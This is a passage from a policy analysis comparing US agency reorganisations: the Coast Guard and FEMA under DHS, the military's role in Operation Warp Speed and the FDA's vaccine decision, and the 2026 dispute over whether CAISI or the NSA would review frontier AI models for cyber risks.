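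Drug patrols lost the most hours, although the Coast Guard counted them as homeland security after the 2002 act. Four other programmes also lost hours, while migrant patrols and ice operations gained them. By far the largest increases went to guarding ports and supporting the military, and the Coast Guard sent 11 ships and nearly 1,200 personnel to the Persian Gulf for the Iraq war. In March 2003 GAO reported that the commandant hoped to return law enforcement to 93 per cent of its earlier level by the end of the year, but drug patrols averaged 56 per cent of their earlier level in that fiscal year.

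Despite the drop in hours, GAO found that performance held steady or improved in all seven programmes for which it had complete figures. The Coast Guard saved 84.2 per cent of mariners in distress in 2001 and 87.7 per cent in 2003, although it spent fewer hours on rescue. Officials explained that they had received fewer distress calls and that boats on security patrol were sometimes already nearby.

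Cuéllar doubts some of these measures. The Coast Guard judges its protection of fisheries by the share of fishermen who follow the rules, counting only the vessels it boards. That share fell only from 98.6 to 97.1 per cent, but fewer patrols could let illegal fishing grow without changing the figure. This is less of a problem for search and rescue, because a failure usually leaves a missing boat or a body.

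### The argument of "Crisis Bureaucracy"

Bush at first opposed a new department, then proposed a larger one than anyone else had. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (*Crisis Bureaucracy*, 2006) think he changed his mind partly to avoid losing a fight in Congress. They attribute the size of his proposal to domestic aims that had little to do with terrorism, above all weakening the agencies' older duties (their "legacy mandates").

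The argument is that presidents who attack regulation openly risk political and legal resistance. Under President Reagan, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency resigned under pressure, and the courts stopped officials from dropping a car-safety rule. A president can avoid such fights by moving a regulator into a department with other priorities and giving it security work without enough money to do it. The regulator's managers then cut the older work themselves, so politicians don't have to vote against programs such as clean water protection.

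Cuéllar gives the federal firearms bureau as an earlier example of the method. Legislators hostile to gun regulation pressed it to take on more criminal investigations without giving it matching resources. The number of licensed gun dealers rose from about 152,000 in 1973 to 251,000 in 1994, while that of inspectors fell from 826 to 800.

For DHS, Cohen and colleagues rely on three pieces of evidence. First, the administration pressed for the largest possible department even though some of its own aides warned that the merger could harm security. Second, legislators and agency staff said at the time that older duties would suffer. Third, the White House promised that the merger would cost nothing extra, while it considered adding the FAA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Cohen and colleagues find this hard to explain unless the White House wanted to affect what those agencies did.

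Cuéllar's later paper adds figures on the effects. Coast Guard spending on environmental protection fell from over $250 million in 2001 to under $150 million in 2005. The Coast Guard issued about 3.8 safety and environmental rules a year in the last six years of the Clinton administration, 2.6 a year in Bush's first two years, and about two a year after it joined DHS. Across the department, the share of resources for work other than homeland security fell from 40 per cent in 2003 to 10 per cent in 2006.

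The timing weakens the claim that the reorganisation caused this. Most of the fall in rules came before the Coast Guard joined DHS, so the change of president may explain it. Cuéllar also cites a 64 per cent fall in the hours spent on environmental protection, but that figure covers the year to March 2003, and the Coast Guard moved only in that final month. He accepts that the decline began earlier and argues that the move made it last. GAO adds that the hours measure the use of ships and aircraft, so they miss much of the environmental and safety work, most of which staff do without either. Cuéllar doubts this because the work depends on inspections, but an inspector can walk aboard a tanker in port. The fall in spending is therefore better evidence than the fall in hours.

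The evidence about motive is even weaker. A president who wanted one department to be responsible for the whole border might also have included a wide range of agencies in it, and a promise not to raise spending helps win support for almost any reorganisation. Cohen and colleagues leave it to historians to decide how far Bush and his advisers intended to weaken the older duties.

A security label does not always hurt civilian work. *‘Securing’ the Nation* (Cuéllar 2009) describes how Franklin Roosevelt's administration used the vagueness of the word "security" to build support for welfare and regulation. Roosevelt moved the Public Health Service from the Treasury, which had little interest in health, to a new Federal Security Agency, which had more. The effect on an agency's civilian work seems to depend more on its new superiors' priorities than on the security label.

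Reorganisation can also change who influences an agency. *The Political Economy of FEMA*, a Mercatus Center study, finds that between the merger and Katrina, states with members on FEMA's congressional oversight committees no longer received more disaster money than other states. But states that mattered politically to the president still had more disaster declarations. This fits the view that the merger shifted power from Congress to the White House, although the merger also removed one source of favouritism.

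### How much of Katrina was conversion?

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, flooded most of New Orleans and killed well over a thousand people. FEMA was slow to send supplies and struggled to find out what was happening. According to WKAR (2006), DHS's inspector general concluded that a focus on terrorism had left the department unable to deal with the aftermath.

According to the Senate inquiry's report, *Hurricane Katrina*, FEMA's director, Michael Brown, said he told Bush after the 2004 Asian tsunami that FEMA could not handle a catastrophe on that scale. He also said he had repeatedly warned White House officials that the agency was not getting the money or staff it needed. Brown had lost his job over Katrina and had reason to blame DHS, but there is other evidence that FEMA was neglected. In July 2004 it ran an exercise with Louisiana officials about an imaginary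 storm that flooded New Orleans, but then postponed some of the follow-up work for lack of money.

Conversion cannot explain everything that went wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA* reported that the Senate inquiry blamed the focus on terrorism, but also the levees' design and officials at every level who failed to grasp how bad the storm was. The Heritage Foundation argued that FEMA had never had the resources for a catastrophe of this size or controlled all the federal money for preparedness. FEMA's record gives this some support. It had failed after Hurricane Andrew, when it was still independent, but coped tolerably with four hurricanes in Florida in 2004, when it was part of DHS.

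The Coast Guard is the best comparison for FEMA. It belonged to the same department and had taken on far more counter-terrorism work, yet it rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans, according to press figures that Cuéllar cites. Its budget had grown by about a third since 2001, its command structure had survived the merger, and its crews rescued people all year round. FEMA had lost staff and was about to lose its remaining preparedness work. A security mission did much less harm when it brought money and left the organisation intact than when it took resources away.

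The terrorism focus probably explains a good part of the poor preparation, but not the broken levees or the late evacuation. Even a better-funded FEMA would have faced a disaster larger than any it had managed.

### Undoing it by law

The Senate committee wanted to abolish FEMA and replace it with a stronger authority within DHS, as Government Technology's *Hurricane Katrina Report and Recommendations Pass Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee* describes. Congress instead kept FEMA and rebuilt it through the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which Bush signed in October 2006.

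The act returned most preparedness work, including grants, to FEMA. It barred the DHS secretary from substantially reducing FEMA's functions without a new law, much as the 2002 act had protected the Coast Guard. It also required FEMA's administrator to know emergency management and have at least five years of executive experience. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, Congress reduced the discretion that had made conversion easy. Bush objected in his signing statement that the qualifications rule excluded many good candidates and limited his power to appoint.

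FEMA's later record suggests that conversion can be reversed, but that reversing it does not guarantee enough capacity. Its response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012 earned much better reviews. After Hurricane Maria devastated Puerto Rico in 2017, FEMA admitted in its own assessment that it had been short of trained staff and had too few supplies on the island. The agency was still useful enough that President Trump had it coordinate the federal pandemic response in March 2020.

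The legal protection also has a gap, because the 2006 requirement applies to a permanent administrator and not to an acting one. In May 2025 Trump, who had not nominated a permanent administrator, made David Richardson acting head of FEMA, although Richardson had no background in managing disasters. A president can also shift FEMA's focus away from disasters without changing the law, since Witt had shifted it toward them in the 1990s largely through leadership, without waiting for a new statute.

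FEMA and the Coast Guard still depend on DHS for their annual funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations* (2026), Congress used to take up the department's funding bill early each year, but the bill has become one of the hardest to pass. A dispute over immigration enforcement can now delay money for hurricane planning and sea rescue.

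## COVID-19 and Operation Warp Speed: military logistics under a civilian health response

The COVID-19 pandemic showed, on a far larger scale than Hurricane Katrina, that a government can have plans, exercises and a responsible agency and still respond badly. When it began, the United States had a health department legally in charge of the response, a detailed pandemic plan and, according to an international ranking, the best preparation in the world. About two months after the first confirmed American case, President Trump gave the lead to a different civilian agency. Two months after that, the Pentagon was helping to run the vaccine programme.

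### The best-prepared country

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. They scored 195 countries on 140 questions about preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks, mostly by checking public documents for laws, plans and facilities. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. The average was about 40. By early January 2022, the United States had reported more than 830,000 deaths, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022). Both countries had by then suffered more deaths per person than most other rich countries.

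Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that the index did not predict how well the mostly rich countries of the OECD coped in the first months of the pandemic. Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores had reported more cases and deaths.

Both studies relied on reported figures, which is a serious weakness because a country that tests few people reports few cases. Poor countries, which tend to score low, also have younger populations, whom the virus killed less often. A larger study in the *Lancet* in 2022 tried to correct for these problems by estimating true infections in 177 countries and adjusting death rates for age. It still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and outcomes up to September 2021. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and each other. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), however, found that higher scores went with lower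 mortality when they adjusted for age and used excess deaths, the number above what earlier years would predict. Several of these researchers had helped create the index, which is a reason for caution but not for dismissing the result. Even in their analysis, the United States did worse than its score predicted.

The index's creators replied to critics that they had measured countries' capabilities, not whether leaders would use them. They had also marked the United States down for poor access to health care and low public trust in government. Their defence is fair, but it implies that an agency's staff, budget and plans do not reliably predict how a president will use them.

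### The lead passes to FEMA

Under federal law, the secretary of health and human services (HHS) leads the public health response to an emergency, and federal plans from 2017 and 2018 named HHS as the lead agency in a pandemic. HHS rehearsed the role in 2019 in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. The report on that exercise was dated January 2020, the month the virus reached the United States. It urged HHS and FEMA to make sure their plans covered who would do what, according to *Lessons Learned from FEMA's Initial Response to COVID-19* (2021), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

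*FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response* (Lee, Horn and colleagues, 2022) describes how leadership of the federal response then changed several times. On 29 January Trump put the HHS secretary, Alex Azar, in charge of a White House task force, and on 26 February he put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the whole federal response. On 13 March HHS issued a pandemic plan adapted for COVID-19, which again named HHS as the lead agency. The same day Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the disaster-relief law that FEMA administers, but wrote that HHS would stay in the lead. Five days later he told FEMA's administrator that FEMA would take over.

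FEMA had never led the response to a disease. After years of concentrating on terrorism, it had turned back to natural disasters, and its plans gave it a supporting role in a pandemic. On 4 March it said it was not preparing for an emergency declaration. It had no seat on the White House task force then, and it declined to testify to a House subcommittee about the response because it had little to say.

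HHS seems to have lost the White House's confidence by then. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which is part of HHS, had sent out faulty test kits in February, and states were competing for masks and ventilators. FEMA had ten regional offices, a large disaster fund and long experience working with governors. It could legally lead the rest of the response because HHS formally kept the lead on public health.

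The adapted plan was out of date within a week, and neither agency revised it. State officials who relied on it would have expected HHS to process their requests for supplies, but FEMA was doing so. The inspector general counted 4,280 requests in FEMA's system in early 2020, some of them duplicates. Staff cleaned the data by hand, leaving 2,772 requests, but FEMA could not fully document how they had done it. FEMA had a written process for allocating ventilators but none for masks and gowns. FEMA concluded that existing plans had not provided for it to take the lead, and that this affected its ability to coordinate the response.

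But confusion had started before FEMA took over. The Hill's *Watchdog report faults chaotic and unsafe response to early pandemic overseas evacuations* describes a GAO finding that agencies argued over who was in charge of bringing home about 1,100 people from Wuhan and a cruise ship in Japan. GAO later added HHS's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk government activities, citing failings that went back years, RISE reported. Leaving HHS in charge would have avoided some of the confusion in March, but the response would probably still have been poor.

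Trump had moved the lead from one civilian agency to another. Military officers helped (a Navy rear admiral ran FEMA's medical supplies group), but the security agencies had no special knowledge to support a claim to lead. According to a majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022), the defence and homeland security departments learned of the virus from the same public report that alerted the CDC.

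### How Operation Warp Speed worked

The government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. Its goal, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), was to produce 300 million doses of vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The secretaries of health and defence co-chaired it. Under them, Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, was chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna, who had run the Army's supply command, was chief operating officer.

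STAT, a medical news site, obtained a July 2020 organisation chart for Operation Warp Speed. About 60 of the roughly 90 leaders on it were military officials, including at least four generals, and many had never worked in health care. The chart overstates the military's share of the work. GAO reported that the Defense Department had 76 officials assigned to the operation in September 2021, while hundreds of people from HHS agencies had worked on it.

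The military's formal role in Operation Warp Speed was wider than the common description of civilians doing the science and soldiers doing the deliveries. In an April 2021 memorandum, the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Defense officials the lead on vaccine development, supply and distribution, and security. The departments shared responsibility for contracting, and HHS led work on treatments. The Defense Department appointed the director of vaccine development, but in practice the director relied on six project teams, one for each vaccine company, all led by HHS officials.

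Officials first chose vaccines and paid for them before anyone knew whether they worked. They backed six candidates based on three technologies so that one failure would not end the whole effort. They also paid for large-scale manufacturing during the clinical trials so that doses would be ready as soon as a trial succeeded, though the government would lose that money if the trial failed.

HHS had signed early deals with three of the companies in March and April 2020. After the launch, the Defense Department did much of the contracting on HHS's behalf, because it had more experienced buyers. For five of the six companies it used "other transaction agreements", which let officials negotiate terms without following many of the usual procurement rules, so terms varied between companies. Pfizer funded its own research and agreed in July 2020 to sell its first 100 million doses for $19.50 each,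 payable only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine. The other five companies took development money and let officials into their factories. This flexibility reduced openness, because officials did not publicly report which member companies received money awarded through an industry consortium.

The departments then gave priority ratings under the Defense Production Act to their contracts with all six vaccine companies and, by December 2020, to 18 supply contracts. Suppliers must fill rated orders before unrated ones. One company used its rating to get filters, bags and the fatty molecules that surround the active ingredient in some vaccines. A rating does not increase the supply of filters, so another customer has to wait. Makers of other life-saving medicines had less access to plants that fill vials, and the Defense Department warned new staff in their handbook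 that the act was "not a miracle solution".

The military also provided people and skills for work other than purchasing. Army engineers oversaw construction at vaccine factories, and officials asked for 16 Defense Department personnel to do quality control at two plants until the operators could hire their own staff.

GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) describes how control over distribution was divided. The joint operation split the supply among 64 states, territories and cities by adult population. A CDC advisory committee recommended who should be vaccinated first, but states could decide otherwise. States also approved orders from hospitals and pharmacies. Pfizer shipped its own doses, and a private distributor shipped the rest. General Perna's staff therefore had a large say in how many doses each state received, but did not choose who got them.

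GAO's reports give these totals. "Obligated" means legally committed, though not necessarily spent.

| Date | Money obligated | Doses |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to January 2021 | About $13 billion | 63.7 million released by manufacturers |
| March 2021 | At least $20 billion | 180.6 million distributed, 147.8 million administered |
| September to October 2021 | At least $29.8 billion | More than 673 million acquired, 1.7 billion under contract |

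Officials had promised that the operation would vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then. States complained that they often did not know how many doses were coming or when, and Perna apologised to governors for his part in the confusion. Even so, no country had ever developed and delivered a new vaccine so quickly.

It is hard to measure how much of this the military contributed. Officials from both departments told GAO that they had needed each other, but they were judging their own work. Two companies recalled having to report the same information several times to different officials. Military planning was also sometimes weak. In 2021, GAO found that the start of one large clinical trial could have slipped by 667 days before the operation's master schedule showed any delay to the vaccine. The clearest military contribution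 was contracting, since HHS still needed the Pentagon's buyers after the operation had ended.

### The FDA's decision

Operation Warp Speed could buy, make and ship a vaccine, but only the FDA, which is part of HHS, could authorise its use. In an emergency, the FDA may allow an unlicensed vaccine if it is reasonable to believe that the vaccine may work and that its known and potential benefits outweigh the risks. That standard is low, and the FDA set a higher one for COVID-19 vaccines. It wanted at least one well-designed phase 3 trial (the large final stage of testing) that showed safety and effectiveness in a "clear and compelling" way.

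The FDA had used its emergency powers less carefully earlier that year. In March 2020 it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted, and withdrew the authorisation in June. In August, on the eve of the Republican convention, it authorised treatment with blood plasma from recovered patients. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, overstated the plasma treatment's benefits and had to apologise.

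Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November. In September the FDA drafted guidance asking companies to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months after the last dose, which made authorisation before the election very unlikely. The White House held the guidance back, and Trump said he might not approve it. On 6 October the FDA published the two-month standard anyway, in briefing papers for a meeting of its outside advisers. The White House cleared the guidance the same day, and Trump called it a "political hit job".

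Pfizer said ten days later that it would not apply before the third week of November. It had also dropped a planned early look at its trial results after talks with the FDA. It announced its results on 9 November and applied on 20 November. The FDA's advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour on 10 December. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day and Moderna's a week later. Both vaccines had proved about 95 per cent effective and had undergone about two months of safety monitoring. The Washington Post reported that Trump's chief of staff had told Hahn to authorise Pfizer's vaccine by the end of 11 December or resign. Hahn disputed this. The FDA already had the evidence, so any such threat could have changed the timing by little more than a day.

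The statute gave the FDA control over the decision, because companies could not lawfully distribute a vaccine without its approval. But the FDA had the same power when it authorised hydroxychloroquine. The law did not require two months of follow-up, and Congress had given the emergency power to the HHS secretary, who delegated it to the FDA. As secretary, Azar could have tried to take it back. In September 2020 he did take back the FDA's power to sign new rules, although HHS said this would not affect vaccines.

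The FDA's expertise made such a step less attractive, because its scientists work through the raw trial data and no other part of the government had a comparable staff for reviewing vaccines. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, helped conceive Operation Warp Speed but left it within days so that he would not be judging his own project. He said publicly that he would resign if the government approved a vaccine before it was shown to be safe and effective.

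The companies probably mattered more. On 8 September 2020 the heads of nine of them, including Pfizer and Moderna, pledged not to seek authorisation until a phase 3 trial had met the requirements of expert regulators such as the FDA. Federal law shielded the companies from most claims over COVID-19 vaccines, but they had reputations and many other products to protect. Nobody can authorise a vaccine that no company has submitted, so the pledge made the White House's pressure on the FDA much less useful.

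The companies were responding to public distrust. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who would definitely or probably get vaccinated had fallen from 72 per cent in May to 51 per cent in September. New York announced that it would review any vaccine itself, and California followed. If the White House had overruled the FDA, it might have had a vaccine before the election, but one that half the country refused to take. This complicates the case for FDA-style review of AI models, because Congress can pass a similar statute but cannot give the reviewers the FDA's reputation.

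The FDA's caution delayed the start of vaccination. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine nine days earlier, and in early December about 2,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19. An earlier start would have saved some lives, but far fewer than the daily death toll suggests, because the first American shipment contained only about 3 million doses.

In 2020 the pressure came from politicians. The Pentagon did not claim authority over the decision, though it had come closer to doing so in 2017, when Congress considered letting the Defense Department authorise unapproved medical products for troops. Military doctors had waited years for the FDA to clear freeze-dried plasma, which medics can carry into battle. Legislators eventually left the decision with the FDA, partly because it agreed to move faster, but required it to give military products quicker attention. The FDA authorised the plasma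 in 2018.

Replacing officials has since proved easier than changing the law. In March 2025 Marks resigned after officials under a new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told him to leave or be fired.

### Handing the work back

The Department of Defense and HHS signed their first agreement in June 2020, and it was due to expire on 31 January 2021. They extended it twice, dropped the name Operation Warp Speed after President Biden took office, and agreed to close the partnership by the end of 2021. According to GAO, they handed the work over to HHS through what the military calls "left-seat, right-seat" training. Defense officials showed their HHS counterparts how to do the work for about a month, then assisted while HHS staff did it.

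The partnership ended on time, but GAO doubted that HHS was ready to take over. HHS had assessed its staffing in seven areas and had no documented plan for the gaps it found in four of them. As of 1 December, Defense had transferred none of the work on supply, production and distribution to HHS, and Defense staff were due to continue it after the deadline. HHS replied that it had completed the transition as planned.

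An expiry date does not guarantee that the military will leave. Bush's wiretapping programme also had one, and he kept renewing it for more than five years. The NSA wanted the intelligence for its own work, whereas the Army had no lasting use for a civilian vaccination campaign. The vaccine programme was also mostly public, so HHS staff could learn the work without waiting for security clearances. A frontier model that finds software flaws would be more like the wiretapping programme, because the NSA would have its own reasons to keep using it after the emergency.

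The Pentagon stayed involved longest in work for which HHS had too few staff. It agreed to keep buying vaccines and supplies for HHS until at least September 2023, which was 21 months after the partnership ended. In 2022 HHS turned its preparedness office into a separate agency, partly so that it could hire and buy faster. COVID-19 vaccines moved to commercial sale in September 2023, leaving the government with far fewer doses to buy.

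## Spring 2026: the contest over which US agency would test frontier AI models

In spring 2026 CAISI, unlike the FDA, could not block a product's release. It could test a model before release only if the company agreed, and neither the company nor the rest of the government had to act on its findings. After Anthropic announced a model that alarmed the White House, officials fought for two months over which agency should do the testing. On 2 June President Trump gave the central decision to the director of the NSA.

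### CAISI's mandate and money

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after an executive order on AI, according to MeriTalk. The Commerce Department housed it in NIST. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the institute's first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, came in August 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute remained, but it had no statute of its own, so its future depended largely on the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

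Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers, study cyber, biological and chemical risks, assess foreign models, and lead "unclassified" evaluations of risks to national security. Lutnick told CAISI to coordinate with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, but did not say who would lead classified evaluations.

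Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to about $30 million, mostly because they cover different periods and sources of money. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, about half of one per cent of NIST's $1.85 billion, according to U.S. House members' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received the same amount in each of the two previous years, for a total of $30 million over three years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reports a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. With half of that loan, CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026. It had a staff of roughly 30.

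Comparisons with Britain's AI Security Institute differ for the same reason. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counts only the $10 million and puts it at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer also counts the loan and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that the institute's budget is $80 million to $90 million.

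CAISI had used this money to complete more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses to use them. Specialists from other agencies joined some of the tests.

### Mythos, and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that the model found more than 10,000 zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before anyone else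 had a similar model.

Finding such flaws had required scarce specialists, which limited how many attacks even a rich criminal group could attempt. A repair can take months to reach a small bank or rural hospital that runs old software. If criminals or a hostile state got a similar model in the meantime, they could attack faster than defenders could respond. Officials also had to accept that a private company had built this tool and was deciding who could use it.

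The Treasury reacted first. According to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement. He described the model's abilities as a "step function change", or sudden jump. He and Vice President JD Vance had already questioned the heads of large technology companies about security in the run-up to Mythos.

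The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", a phrase quoted in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gold's *'It feels like early COVID'* describes the dispute as being about safeguards against use in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use to sabotage its systems. A federal court ruled against the designation in August, with a related case still pending. Anthropic worked closely with the White House throughout.

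The dispute seems to have reached CAISI in April. The Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, but the White House forced him out after four days. Some officials blamed the dispute for his removal. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that the department then picked Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. CAISI's director was therefore new to the job when the fight over its future began.

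### The deleted announcement and the cancelled signing

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which gave it arrangements with five of the leading American developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* stated that the agreements supported testing in classified environments. This went beyond the unclassified evaluations Lutnick had assigned CAISI a year earlier, and the NSA could reasonably have seen it as a move into its own area of responsibility.

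Rozen (2026) found on 11 May that the announcement had disappeared (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). According to The Next Web, CAISI's staff were told to remove it but did not know why. Gold's sources later said that the White House thought the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign. The agreements apparently survived, because CAISI kept testing models.

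The conflict became public the same month. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* described a split between Commerce officials and national security aides that one participant called a "knife fight". According to The Next Web, the most ambitious proposal came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity from the White House. His office wanted a large AI evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

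A third group wanted as little review as possible, whichever agency did it. TAG24's *Trump calls off signing of AI executive order* identifies David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI adviser, as its leading figure, and Bessent, who was pressing for safeguards, as his opponent. Under the draft order, companies would voluntarily show their most advanced models to the government before release. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reported that one version allowed up to 90 days for this, while some companies wanted less time, such as 14 days.

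Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. "I really thought that could've been a blocker," he said. He also said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

It is unclear what CAISI lost when Trump cancelled the signing. The Next Web reports that the draft order would have given it a formal mandate, but Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) describes tasks for the National Cyber Director, the Treasury and the NSA, among others, and none for CAISI.

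### Who decides under the order of 2 June

Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, twelve days later. It gives three officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary review framework with developers. The officials are the treasury secretary, the defence secretary acting through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that defends federal networks. They must consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary acting through NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI.

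The benchmark sets a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The text states that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Grammatically, this could refer only to setting the threshold, but Horizon and the law firm Ropes & Gray both take it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's head, along with other Pentagon officials where appropriate. NIST can comment on the benchmark's design, but the NSA need not consult it about a particular model.

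A participating company may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose. That period comes before a limited release like Project Glasswing, and the order does not mention a wait before general release. The order also rules out reading any of this as a mandatory licence, and it sets no penalty for companies that don't take part. The decision that the NSA won the right to make therefore doesn't oblige anyone to act for now. Ropes & Gray warn that such voluntary arrangements tend to become expected once most competitors join.

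The order also covers only cyber abilities. It left CAISI's work on biological and chemical risks where it was, though without any new support.

Three days later Trump signed a companion memorandum on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to fifteen officials, and the commerce secretary is not among them. It contains several assignments that resemble CAISI's work:

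- The NSA's AI Security Center, with the defence and energy secretaries and the Director of National Intelligence, had 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. These could include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff, and joint red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker.
- The defence secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence had the same period to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security.
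- The president's science adviser and the budget director had 90 days to plan computing facilities for the security agencies, including an AI test range.

Most of this concerns systems that the government itself uses, so leaving Commerce out is less significant than it looks. The exception is the first item, in which the memorandum directed another agency to build its own relations with AI companies, even though CAISI was supposed to be the industry's main contact for testing.

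The memorandum also made the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system the military relies on. They must also end contracts for their national security systems, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year for purposes including testing and sharing threat intelligence. With a waiver, the NSA could keep testing a company's models after the Pentagon had stopped buying them.

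CAISI soon lost its public role as well. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a June Wall Street Journal report, says that Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the order. The report says CAISI was still testing models and coordinating with other agencies, but Gold's sources later said it had to stay away from interagency meetings. Some officials complained that the order had created a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

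### Clearances, trust and speed

The intelligence agencies' best argument rested on the NSA's knowledge of which flaws foreign hackers already use and how the government protects its classified networks. That knowledge makes it much easier to judge whether a model's attack is new and dangerous. The NSA also has many more cyber specialists than CAISI. Keeping tests secret also prevents companies from training their models to do well on the specific questions, and attackers from studying the results for hints.

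But the NSA could have brought this knowledge to tests that CAISI ran. Its AI Security Center already worked with CAISI on evaluations, and the May agreements provided for classified testing and for evaluators from across government. The NSA's knowledge meant that it had to take part, which few people disputed, but was a less persuasive reason to give it the final word. The agency also had the same conflict of interest that it had in encryption, because a model that finds unknown flaws is as useful for spying on foreign networks as for repairing American ones.

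All the testing depended on companies handing over unreleased models, sometimes stripped of safeguards, and Commerce officials argued that companies would be less willing to give them to a spy agency. They also warned that other countries would see testing by a spy agency as a weapon. Ropes & Gray makes a similar point about foreign developers, whose own governments may object if they submit a model to an American signals intelligence agency. Because the threshold is classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered.

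A civilian body can also publish its findings. In the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), senators praised CAISI for publishing comparisons of Chinese models and argued that open findings help other researchers. A classified benchmark prevents the outside checking that NIST's encryption competitions relied on.

It is less clear how much the companies' trust in CAISI mattered. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI and give it more resources, which is some evidence that the trust was real, although a company might also like a tester with no power over it. Anthropic cooperated with the White House even while suing to overturn a Pentagon designation. Companies might have accepted testing by the NSA too, if only because the government had other ways to hurt them.

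Sacks and his allies thought that overzealous testing would slow deployment whichever agency ran it. A fixed waiting period delays a release by the same number of days whether or not the testers find anything, and 90 days could use up most of a developer's short lead over a rival. The wait also delays access for people who would use the model to repair software. With a staff of 30, even a sensible review process could develop a backlog.

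This argument fits Mythos badly. Anthropic kept the model from the public for about two months without a government order, then released a version with additional safeguards in June. The argument is stronger for a model whose dangers are less obvious, or for a company whose closest rival is a few weeks behind.

### What routines and bargaining predict

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), his book on the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison developed two models that are relevant to this contest. He thought people too often explain a government's actions by imagining it as one person with clear aims.

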